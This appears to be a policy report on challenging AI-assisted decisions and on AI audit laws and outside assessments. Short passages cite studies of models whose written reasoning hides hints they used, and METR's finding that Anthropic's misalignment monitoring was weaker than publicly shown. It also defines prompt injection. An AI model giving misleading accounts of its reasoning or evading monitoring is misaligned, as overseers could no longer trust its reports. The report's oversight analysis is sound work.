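The UK act replaced Britain's version of Article 22. It lets organisations make most solely automated decisions without one of the old justifications, if they offer the safeguards in the table. Stricter conditions still apply to sensitive data, including health records such as the hospital letter. The claimant would have to show that the officer's involvement was not meaningful, and the government can make regulations about what that means. But she can request the homelessness review however the council reached its decision. A right that depends on the decision is more reliable here than one that depends on the technology, although she may still not learn that the office used AI.

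#### California

California's regulations define human involvement more precisely. According to Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. An officer who reads only the summary does not meet the second requirement, so the regulations would apply to the decision. The person affected would still need a way to find out what the officer had read. But the regulations bind only businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue, so they would not cover a public housing office.

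When a business offers an appeal, its reviewer must consider the information the person sends in but only "may" consider other sources, The National Law Review explains. The reviewer must therefore consider a missing letter if a tenant encloses it with her appeal, but may never look for it if she doesn't know it went missing.

California has also passed a separate law for workers, SB 947, which addresses the problem of human reviewers who merely approve AI decisions. According to Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026), which relays a CNBC report, employers that rely primarily on AI output to dismiss or discipline someone must have a human reviewer corroborate the decision with additional information, such as personnel files or peer reviews. They must also give the worker written notice, a description of the data used, and the name of a person who can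 explain the decision.

#### Colorado

Colorado's statute, the most detailed of the five, replaces a 2024 act that never took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May, in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), that a lawsuit by xAI could delay the new statute, but in late November Zweifel-Keegan still gave the start date as 1 January 2027.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers technology that makes decisions alone and technology that helps a person make them. After an adverse decision, the deployer has 30 days to describe the tool's part in it and explain the affected person's rights. On request, the deployer must also name the tool, its version and its developer, as far as the developer has supplied that information. Anyone who reviews the decision must have training and authority, must consider the available primary evidence, and must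 not default to the system's output. Such a reviewer would read the claimant's file and find the letter.

The gap is an exemption for tools that a person uses solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review. The housing office's tool is not exempt because it also recommends refusals. But if the office turned off the recommendations and kept the summaries, it would have a good argument that the act no longer applied. The officer could still refuse the claim because the summary omitted the hospital letter. According to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, the exemption remains in the state's draft rules.

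The exemption makes some sense for a spell-checker or a translation that someone checks, but much less for an LLM that chooses what a busy officer will see, because leaving out a fact can settle a case as surely as a recommendation can. Public bodies may also fall outside the act. It covers decisions about public benefits but defines a deployer as a person "doing business in Colorado", and a city housing office might argue that this definition excludes it.

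According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the office must adopt the rules by 1 January 2027. The main dispute is over how to prove that a tool influenced a decision. The October draft presumes influence if the output was about the person, the decision maker reviewed it, and it matched the outcome. Crenshaw (2026) objects for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this confuses correlation with causation, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. A careful officer who independently agrees with an accurate tool would always trigger the presumption.

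The objection is logically correct, but the deployer can rebut the presumption, and only the deployer has the evidence. An officer who read the file will usually have left some trace of doing so, whereas an applicant cannot prove that the officer didn't read it. Seyfarth, a law firm, notes that the rules could require organisations to keep evidence that a person exercised independent judgement. The industry group CCIA (2026) asked for the opposite presumption, that a general-purpose AI tool falls outside the act wherever a human keeps full authority to decide. The housing officer has full authority but seldom uses it, so that rule would exclude the cases that most need review.

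The phrase "commercially reasonable" could also weaken the right, because a company might say that reviews cost too much. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* reports that the draft reverses the presumption for severe and irreversible denials of basic human needs, which may well include the loss of a home. The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organisations told the state in October that deployers could still use parts of the draft to evade responsibility.

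### The record a reviewer needs

A reviewer can recalculate a conventional credit score from the same data and formula. An LLM may give a different answer each time, as Yorke found with repeated runs of one set-up. Suppose the housing tool omits the claimant's letter in one run out of twenty. A reviewer who runs her file again has only a 5% chance of seeing the omission. The reviewer would need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, because the chance that all 59 include the letter is about 5%. Even then, the reviewer would know only that the tool can omit the letter. If the office kept the original summary, the reviewer could check whether the tool omitted it in the claimant's case.

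The original model may also be gone. Under the deadlines for a homelessness review, a case can end eleven weeks after the refusal. By then, an office that uses a model alias such as DeepSeek's could easily be running a different model. Choosing a fixed snapshot helps until the provider retires it.

A model's explanation of itself is no substitute for a record. Konrad and colleagues cite experiments in which models that wrote out their reasoning often did not mention a hint they had used from the prompt. An office that gave a claimant such an explanation as its reasons could mislead her, and would struggle to meet the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, which requires an account of the procedure actually applied.

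To answer a challenge properly, the office needs to keep the following for each decision.

| Record | What a reviewer can establish from it |
|---|---|
| The applicant's file as it stood that day, with the date each document arrived | Whether the office had the hospital letter |
| The full text sent to the model, including the system prompt and retrieved documents | Whether the letter reached the model |
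| The model snapshot, the host, the settings, and any filter or routing that intervened | Which system produced the answer |
| The complete output, before anyone edited it | Whether the summary mentioned the letter, and what the tool recommended |
| The documents the officer opened, the changes made and the officer's own reasons | Whether a person really decided |
| The notice, the refusal letter, the challenge and its result | Whether the office met its duties, and whether the same error keeps recurring |

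The fifth row is most likely to cause trouble, because it involves monitoring staff as well as software. An officer might open every document for a second just to create a good record. A short written reason that refers to the evidence is harder to fake, though an LLM could draft that too.

Existing laws require less than this table does. Colorado requires deployers to keep records showing their compliance for three years. Under the statute, these "may include" version identifiers and change logs, but it doesn't mention prompts or outputs. The AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. Six months is long enough for an English homelessness review, but the Ombudsman normally accepts complaints for up to twelve months after a person learns of the problem, so a council that deleted its logs after six could have none left when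 someone complains.

Some of the information has to come from further up the supply chain, the subject of *From Stem to Stern* (2024). Colorado requires developers to document their tools for deployers and tell them about material updates, but only if the developers marketed, configured or sold the tool for consequential decisions. A housing office that built its own tool on a general-purpose model may have no right to this information. Its contract should require the provider to name the model snapshot and give notice of changes, or the office should choose a provider that publishes this information.

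Colorado's October draft would also let a person obtain the recommendation or other inference the tool produced about her. Crenshaw warns that people could use disclosed scores to work out how a company's model functions and then defraud it. This is a real risk for a fraud score, but a weak reason to withhold a plain-English summary of the claimant's own housing file, which she could check for missing facts in a few minutes.

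### One decision, a whole system and a reported flaw

The claimant is challenging her own refusal. Other applicants might object to something broader, such as a prompt that limits every summary to 200 words, or any use of a model to recommend refusals. Her hospital letter is little evidence for either objection. These applicants would need a sample of cases, the office's test results and the prompt, and they would want the council to change or suspend the tool and reopen earlier decisions.

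The law gives much less help with collective challenges. An essay on Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, points out that rights and remedies in court generally concern a decision's effect on particular individuals. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* proposes several forms of a group right to contest AI systems, which would give affected groups rights of their own rather than just invitations to comment. Almada would let people contest a system's assumptions and design choices before it does any harm. A tenants' association could then have opposed the 200-word limit before the office adopted it, when it would have been very easy to change.

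Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the new act, which gives individuals no new right to sue. If a company ignores a request for review, the person can complain to the attorney general or rely on older laws, such as those against discrimination. Until 2030, a company gets 60 days to correct a violation that the attorney general considers curable, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly. For the first year, the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 to cover an expected extra 0.4 of a full-time post, which will not pay for many investigations.

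Reporting a flaw is different again, because the person who reports it need not have been harmed by it. A housing officer might notice that the tool drops scanned letters and tell the council's technical staff, or a researcher might tell the developer. This can be the quickest way to get the tool repaired, especially when the cause lies in the weights or in a supplier's scanning software, which a housing reviewer has no power to change. But the report doesn't reopen anyone's case. Even after the developer fixes the fault, the claimant is still homeless unless the council searches its records for people whose letters were dropped.

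## Which audits are required, and what outside assessors have done so far

To repair a tool that drops hospital letters, someone needs access to the tool, the model or the company behind it, and the law seldom requires companies to give outsiders that access. New York City requires audits of automated hiring tools. Illinois is the only American state that requires developers of the most capable models to hire outside auditors, and that requirement starts in January 2028. The other measures are rules for auditors, promises, or voluntary arrangements that companies and governments have tried.

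| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who must undergo an audit or test | Main date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Large developers of frontier models, every year | From 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Law | Nobody | Criteria for designated auditors due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Law | Nobody, but auditors must register | From 1 January 2029 |
| Virginia HB 797 | Law ordering a study | Nobody | Report due 1 November 2026 |
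| White House accord | Pledge | The six companies that signed, by their own promise | Auditors hired by 31 December 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Nobody | None |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary code | Signatories' most capable models, with exceptions | Published in July 2025 |
| Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI | In practice | Nobody; both companies volunteered | Announced October and November 2026 |
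| Singapore's assurance pilot | Completed, with a successor | Nobody; deployers volunteered | 2025 |

### Illinois: a yearly audit from 2028

SB 315 passed the Illinois Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Most of the law resembles the California and New York laws on safety frameworks and incident reports. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that advocates had also pushed for outside oversight in those two states, without success.

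The audit duty applies to "large frontier developers", which the act defines by the same thresholds of computing power and revenue as California's SB 53. A company that meets the thresholds later gets 90 days before the duty begins. The framework and audit requirements start in January 2028. Other parts of the act start in January 2027, including a duty to file an ownership and contact statement with the state, though the law firm Cooley gives January 2028 as the start of the whole act.

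#### What the auditor checks

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor examines whether the developer has complied with section 10, which imposes much the same duties as SB 53 on safety frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of risk from internal use, and misleading statements.

Suppose a developer's framework promises that staff will test every new model's skill at cyberattacks and hold back any model that scores above a set limit. The auditor would check whether staff ran the test, what the model scored, and whether the company released it despite a score above the limit. If the company also claimed to have tested the released snapshot, the auditor could check that claim, because a false statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk would violate the same section.

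The developer sets its own thresholds, so the auditor need not decide whether they are sensible. But the auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether it has put senior people with enough authority in charge of them. A company with a good framework could therefore get a critical report if nobody there is able to enforce it.

Section 15 of the act requires developers to report critical safety incidents. Read literally, the act does not require the auditor to check whether the developer reported every incident, although the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to them. Levi and colleagues describe the audit more broadly, as covering the act's obligations in general.

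#### What the auditor can see

The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it published in redacted form. The act does not mention running tests on a model, so an auditor could argue that checking a test result requires access to the model, while the developer could argue that its records are enough. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of assurance levels. Even at the lowest level, the auditor tests several versions of a model, so an audit of documents alone might not meet it.

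The developer may protect its secrets by making auditors work on its premises and restricting copying and note-taking. These precautions are reasonable for details that could help an attacker. But if the developer applied them to everything, auditors would struggle to document their work well enough for others to repeat it.

The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and to have experience employing or contracting experts in frontier safety. No generally accepted criteria for AI audits are detailed enough yet, so the first auditors will partly have to decide what that phrase means. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

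#### What the public and the state receive

The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a copy of the report, with appropriate redactions, within 30 days of receiving the report. The report must list the people who worked on the audit, their methods and the kinds of information they reviewed. Readers should therefore be able to tell an audit that tested a model from one that only examined files.

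The developer must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Both offices may ask for access to the report, but the act again allows the developer to redact it. The audit provisions give them no clear right to an unredacted report, though the legislature evidently thought they might obtain some, because another clause exempts unredacted audit reports in their possession from public records requests.

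A developer that fails to have an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at their second assurance level, which is moderately thorough, would cost $1 million or more, so the maximum first fine is about the price of such an audit. Later fines could be higher, and a company that openly refused an audit would also have to explain itself to customers and investors.

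An unfavourable report does not itself lead to a fine, but a developer's failure to follow its own framework is a separate violation, and the attorney general could use the report to find one. Cooley warns its clients that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. This benefits the public, but it also gives developers a reason to negotiate over the reports' wording. Only the attorney general, not individuals, can sue under the act.

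#### The time before the first reports

The act requires developers to hire an auditor every year but sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. The 30-day publication deadline starts only when the developer receives the report, so the first public reports may not appear until well into 2028 or later. MultiState points out that the delay gives people roughly a year and a half from the act's passage to build the expertise the act calls for. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires one.

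A federal rule could replace parts of the state scheme. If the Illinois agency designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document as equivalent, a developer can declare that it will follow that document instead. Breaking the federal rule then counts as breaking the Illinois act. To qualify, the federal document must require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. A voluntary promise to hire an auditor would probably not be enough.

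### California and Virginia: rules for auditors

California approved two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026, and neither requires a company to have an audit. SB 813 creates a status for auditors, and AB 1405 creates a register of them.

Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency can designate an auditor that has shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems or models as an independent verification organisation (IVO). The agency must publish the application requirements and criteria, and set up procedures for suspending an IVO, by 1 January 2028. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), it must consider whether an applicant has competent staff, manages conflicts of interest and is free from control by the companies it assesses. An IVO may charge market rates but may not accept a fee that depends on its findings.

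The law covers AI systems as well as models and has no threshold for computing power or revenue. An IVO could therefore examine a housing office's summarising tool, which the Illinois audits will never cover. But the housing office would have to choose to be examined, because SB 813 expressly does not require anyone who develops, deploys or operates an AI system to hire an IVO. The office of State Senator Jerry McNerney, the law's sponsor, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

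Earlier versions gave companies a much stronger reason to volunteer. According to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early draft gave a developer a defence against claims for injury or property damage if its model was certified by an approved private body at the time of the harm. A later draft replaced the defence with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut. The final law contains neither. It makes an audit that follows one of the identified standards "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system.

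A company can show a jury its audit as evidence that it was careful, and the injured person can reply that the audit didn't cover the part that failed. This seems a sensible compromise, because under the first draft a certificate could have defeated the claim of someone who had no say in who issued it. But it also leaves a company that expects a bad report with little reason to ask for one.

IVOs must report each year to the agency and the legislature on their standards, their methods and any change in funding that could affect their independence. They do not have to report what they found about the systems they audited.

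#### A register of auditors

From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. The term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an organisation needs to comply with state law. A firm that tests a housing tool for accuracy at the council's request would probably not need to register, since no state law requires the test. An audit done only to comply with Illinois law would probably not count either, as the register lists the California laws under which each auditor works.

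For now, then, the register will have few compulsory audits to cover. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405*, which analysed an earlier version of the bill, presented the register as preparation in case the law later requires such audits. Industry associations including TechCA opposed that version, while Oakland Privacy and Transparency Coalition.ai supported it.

The rules for the audits are fairly demanding. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires the auditor's report to give the scope, the results with supporting documents, and possible remedies for each fault. The report must also list anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess, and any important gap in the evidence or access. An auditor who wanted to test the housing office's tool on long files but received only short ones would have to record that. Illinois requires a description of the auditor's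 methods but has no equally direct duty to report gaps. However, under AB 1405 the report goes to the audited company, and no one is required to publish it.

Auditors must keep the evidence behind their results for ten years. They may not audit a system they helped design or run, or assign anyone to an audit who held a position of responsibility in the audited area during the previous 12 months. People working on an audit may not seek or accept a job with the audited company during the audit. An earlier draft would also have banned them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but the legislature removed that ban.

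Licensed accountants can meet several of these requirements by following their profession's standards. The agency can investigate complaints about other auditors, remove them from the register after giving them a chance to respond, and refer them to the attorney general. Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website, though few people will know enough about a confidential audit to do so.

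#### Virginia's study

Virginia's HB 797 only orders a study. The Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) directs a legislative commission to examine whether the state could set up a scheme for independent verification organizations (IVOs), which would assess whether AI models and applications follow best practice in preventing injury and property damage. The commission must consider whether measurable indicators of risk exist, what other states do and what a scheme would cost. If it favours a scheme, it must also consider licensing. Its report was due on 1 November 2026. The legislature gave the commission $25,000 for the study, according to the budget amendment *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026).

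### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with President Trump at the White House (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

The companies promised to adopt "robust internal controls", to have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls were working, and to have a board committee consider the findings of internal and external auditors. The agreement is voluntary. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that Trump called it "morally binding" and that the text allows the steps to be turned into law "over time".

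The accord originally had no dates. The White House published some in early December, and Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | An in-house team that watches over model safety; the appointment of an outside auditor; a public plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
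| End of January 2027 | Minimum internal standards for those controls; if possible, a compliance review by an independent committee of the board |

The companies have promised to hire auditors a year before Illinois requires it. But no date is set for finishing the audit, so a company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract. The order is also awkward, because the auditor is supposed to assess whether a company's controls work, but the company has another month to settle the minimum standards for those controls. An auditor hired in December might usefully advise on the standards first. But an auditor who helped write them would later be assessing their own work, which AB 1405 forbids.

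The accord's five commitments do not include publishing the auditor's findings. In Illinois, the public will at least get a summary and a redacted report. Under the accord, the main reader is the company's own board. Given a critical report, the board can change what managers do, and directors who ignore it take a risk, but customers and affected people may never learn what it contained.

### Federal proposals and confidential reviews

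Congress has not enacted an audit requirement like the one in Illinois. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) is a discussion draft dated 2 June 2026 and has no legal force.

On the same day, Trump issued an executive order that asks developers to let the government examine new models early. The final order allows 30 days for this voluntary review, down from 90 in an earlier version, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). A shorter review delays a release less but gives testers less time to find abilities that take skill to bring out.

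Officials finished the framework for these reviews by the 1 August deadline. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that when they were about to brief companies on it, the White House would not comment on whether it would publish the document. A company outside the briefing might have to decide whether to volunteer without knowing the terms. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president on 9 September to make the framework public. If the procedure stays secret, outsiders cannot know what a successful review means, and publishing it need not reveal anyone's model weights or the test questions.

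Government testers have long-standing arrangements with developers. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, then part of the Commerce Department, test their major models before and after release. Later that year the institute and its British counterpart, now called the AI Security Institute, published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The tests measured the models' abilities in areas such as biology, cyberattacks and software development. They did not examine whether the companies followed their own rules.

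The Commerce Department's current testing centre is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which has raised concerns about the centre's independence. A public body doesn't depend on developers' fees, but its staff may come under political pressure.

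### Outside testing in Europe and Vietnam

The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, asks signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, whereas California's SB 53 only requires companies to describe how they use outside evaluators. A signatory can skip independent testing if the new model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company has searched properly and found no suitable evaluator. The second exception is understandable because the profession is small, but it means a shortage of evaluators weakens the requirement.

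Signatories to the code also agree that, after release, they will give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with few safeguards, so the evaluators can look for serious risks. This would help the small research groups whose work commercial terms of service may discourage. But companies that do not sign the code can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act.

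Even if a tool like the housing office's counts as high-risk under the AI Act, Article 43 lets its provider carry out the required conformity assessment without an outside body. Vietnam's law is stricter about who does the checking. According to Cooley, it requires high-risk systems to undergo conformity assessments, audits and independent testing before deployment and again after significant changes. Repeating the checks after significant changes suits systems built on LLMs, provided the authorities can say which changes are significant.

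### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Some developers already give outsiders more access than any of these laws clearly requires. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October 2026, Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access much like that of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic compared the six to resident bank examiners, who supervise large banks from inside. It cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

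OpenAI followed in November with agreements described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

Under these arrangements, an assessor who is present for months can follow a question from one document to the next and ask the people who made a decision, whereas an auditor with a fixed list of documents has to know in advance what to ask for. The two companies' terms also affect readers differently. Delaying publication can give a company time to fix a weakness before attackers learn of it, but it can also keep an unwelcome finding from readers until after the model is released. An agreed scope focuses the work but may exclude the most troubling part of the company.

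#### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026, shows what an outside assessor can add to a company's own report. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

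METR's best guess was that the claim was right. It thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one arose.

These reasons matter more than the conclusion. If the risk is low because of strong safeguards, it might stay low when the next model is more capable, but if it is low because the current model's abilities are limited, that gives little reassurance about the next one, whatever the company's present controls. Someone who saw only that METR had agreed with Anthropic, or a buyer who saw only a certificate, would not know why the risk was judged low.

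METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report, and after seeing them METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This supports the argument by Brundage and colleagues for letting an independent expert see confidential facts. It also shows that a company can withhold details while the public still learns how they affected the assessor's conclusions, if the assessor is free to describe that effect.

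METR's review covered only one section of Anthropic's report and one type of risk. Its finding does not show whether a customer's tool works properly. In a separate review, METR also found gaps in how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents.

### Singapore's trial with deployers

Singapore has tried outside testing on products built with generative AI. The AI Verify Foundation, which the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority set up, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. The foundation matched 17 organisations that had built or were using such products with 16 specialist testing firms, and published the lessons in May.

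The products varied widely. SoftServe tested a Changi General Hospital tool that summarises medical reports, which is close to the task in the housing office. Resaro tested an assistant for investigators from Tookitaki, which sells software for detecting money laundering. Advai tested CheckMate, a service that helps people check suspicious messages. Each tester had to find out what the product was for before deciding what counted as a failure.

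Deciding what to test was one of the main difficulties. General benchmarks, which measure a model's average abilities, were often a poor guide to the risks of a particular product. A hospital needs to know whether a summary leaves out a finding that changes a patient's treatment, and a fraud investigator needs to know whether an explanation matches the transactions. The participants had to agree on these questions with people who knew the work.

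They also found that suitable test data seldom existed. Records of past use tend to contain few of the rare or awkward cases that reveal faults. Testers could generate artificial cases with another model, but they needed experts to check that the cases were realistic and the expected answers right. A housing office would need experienced officers to write or review invented files, which would take them away from real applicants.

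Testing only the final answer often gave too little information to locate a fault. In a product with several steps, such as a document search followed by a summary, the testers learned more by examining each step. They used judge models to mark large numbers of answers, but had to write the judges' instructions carefully and compare the results with human judgements. The housing office would face much the same problems in testing its own tool, and hiring an outside firm would not remove them.

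The organisations had volunteered and worked closely with their testers, so the pilot shows that such testing is possible with a willing deployer. It gives little indication of what an auditor would find at an organisation with something to hide. Its lessons are about how to test, and its results cannot be used as a failure rate for the industry.

In July 2025 the foundation and the Infocomm Media Development Authority turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. It extends the work to AI agents and to risks such as data leaks and prompt injection, in which text hidden in a document gives the model unwanted instructions. The authority also used lessons from the pilot in a starter kit for testing products built on LLMs. The draft covered invented facts, undesirable content, the disclosure of confidential data and resistance to hostile prompts. A small council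 that could not afford a specialist firm could begin with these tests, but would still have to add its own test for missing hospital letters.

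## Whether auditors chosen and paid by the company can be relied on

Illinois will let each developer choose and pay its own auditor, and the White House accord does not require a different arrangement. A council that wanted an outside check on its housing tool would probably hire a firm in the same way. An auditor hired like this knows that it may lose the next contract if its report is harsh.

People who trust such auditors argue that an audit firm's business depends on its reputation, so it could lose far more than one client's fees if a false report came to light. Desai adds that auditors of accounts, cybersecurity and privacy have spent decades developing standards of competence and independence, and that AI auditors can adopt similar ones. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report is some evidence for this view, since METR criticised Anthropic even though the company controls METR's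 access.

Critics answer that the company controls access as well as the fee. Brundage and colleagues note that assessors need a developer's cooperation to see its future models, which may make them reluctant to publish bad news even if they take no money from the developer. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they are conceding a weakness in their own field. Many assessors are also small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they assess, according to Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI*.

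Auditors who work inside the company also face social pressure. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents, but he also thinks an auditor who has a desk at the company and goes to staff drinks will find it hard to criticise friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

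If auditors soften their findings, the audit can do harm, because the company can show the report to customers and courts. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed scheme could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

Concern for its reputation will keep an auditor honest only if a false report is likely to be discovered. A customer who reads the summary of an AI audit can't repeat the work, and a person refused housing will probably never see the summary.

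### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on this question comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996 the state has required certain highly polluting plants to commission a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

The system's rules included several of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. The regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report. But plants chose and paid their auditors, and hardly anyone checked the results. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly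 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator on 473 plants. They randomly placed about half the plants under new rules and left the others under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

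1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

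Near the end, the colleges took readings at a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney gases, while the colleges put the figure at 59%. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

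The new rules cut these false readings by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. So the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest or more skilful auditors.

Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. (The four economists belong to J-PAL, a research network.) The fall came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The dirtiest plants probably cleaned up because an honest report was likely to bring them a severe penalty. When a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, the regulator threatened closure or cut off its utilities over 70% of the time, but it did so less than 10% of the time when the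 excess was under half the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the reform's cost at about $1,300 per plant and its benefit at $7,300. According to 3ie (2019), which had funded the study, the regulator approved similar rules in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random across the state, so neither auditors nor officials can influence the choice.

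### What carries over to AI

The experiment shows that certificates, rotation and threatened penalties can all fail when the client picks the auditor and nobody repeats the auditor's work. Duflo and colleagues believe the same conflict of interest exists in every market for outside audits. The experiment can't show how often auditors of AI systems slant their reports, because it didn't involve AI and the two settings differ in important ways.

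Pollution is measured by a standard method against a legal limit, so inspectors can catch a false reading by measuring again. A second tester could check a count of missing hospital letters in much the same way. But catastrophic risk has no agreed measure, so if a second auditor disagreed with the first, that would not show that the first had been lenient.

Gujarat also had many plants and dozens of audit firms, whereas there are only a few leading AI developers and specialist assessors. Random assignment might therefore send a team that lacks the right expertise. A new team also needs time to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where that learning is expensive.

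Concern for reputation may keep auditors honest more effectively in AI than it did in Gujarat, where the regulator barely read the reports, because journalists, rivals and researchers read what METR publishes. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors in a market with few firms have more reason to protect their names, but say recent American history suggests this is not enough without oversight. They were writing a few years after credit rating agencies, paid by the issuers of the securities they rated, had helped bring on the 2008 financial crisis.

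Someone also has to act on an honest report. In Illinois, an unfavourable audit does not itself lead to a fine, so a better auditor might make the report more accurate without changing the company's behaviour.

The experiment tested the four parts together, so a legislature that copied only the central fund could not expect the same results. If nobody repeated the tests, a company could still reward a lenient auditor in other ways. There is some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped on its own, because auditors reported noticeably higher pollution as soon as the bonus began. But every auditor under the new rules got it at the same time, so something else may have contributed.

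### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 shows how an audit requirement can fail before an audit begins. Since July 2023, the city has required employers that use automated tools in hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor check the tools every year for race and gender bias. Employers must publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. The law covers many kinds of scoring and ranking software, and the evidence on it is not about LLMs.

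For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because each employer has wide discretion over whether its tool is covered. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer doesn't use such a tool, has decided the law doesn't apply, or is ignoring it.

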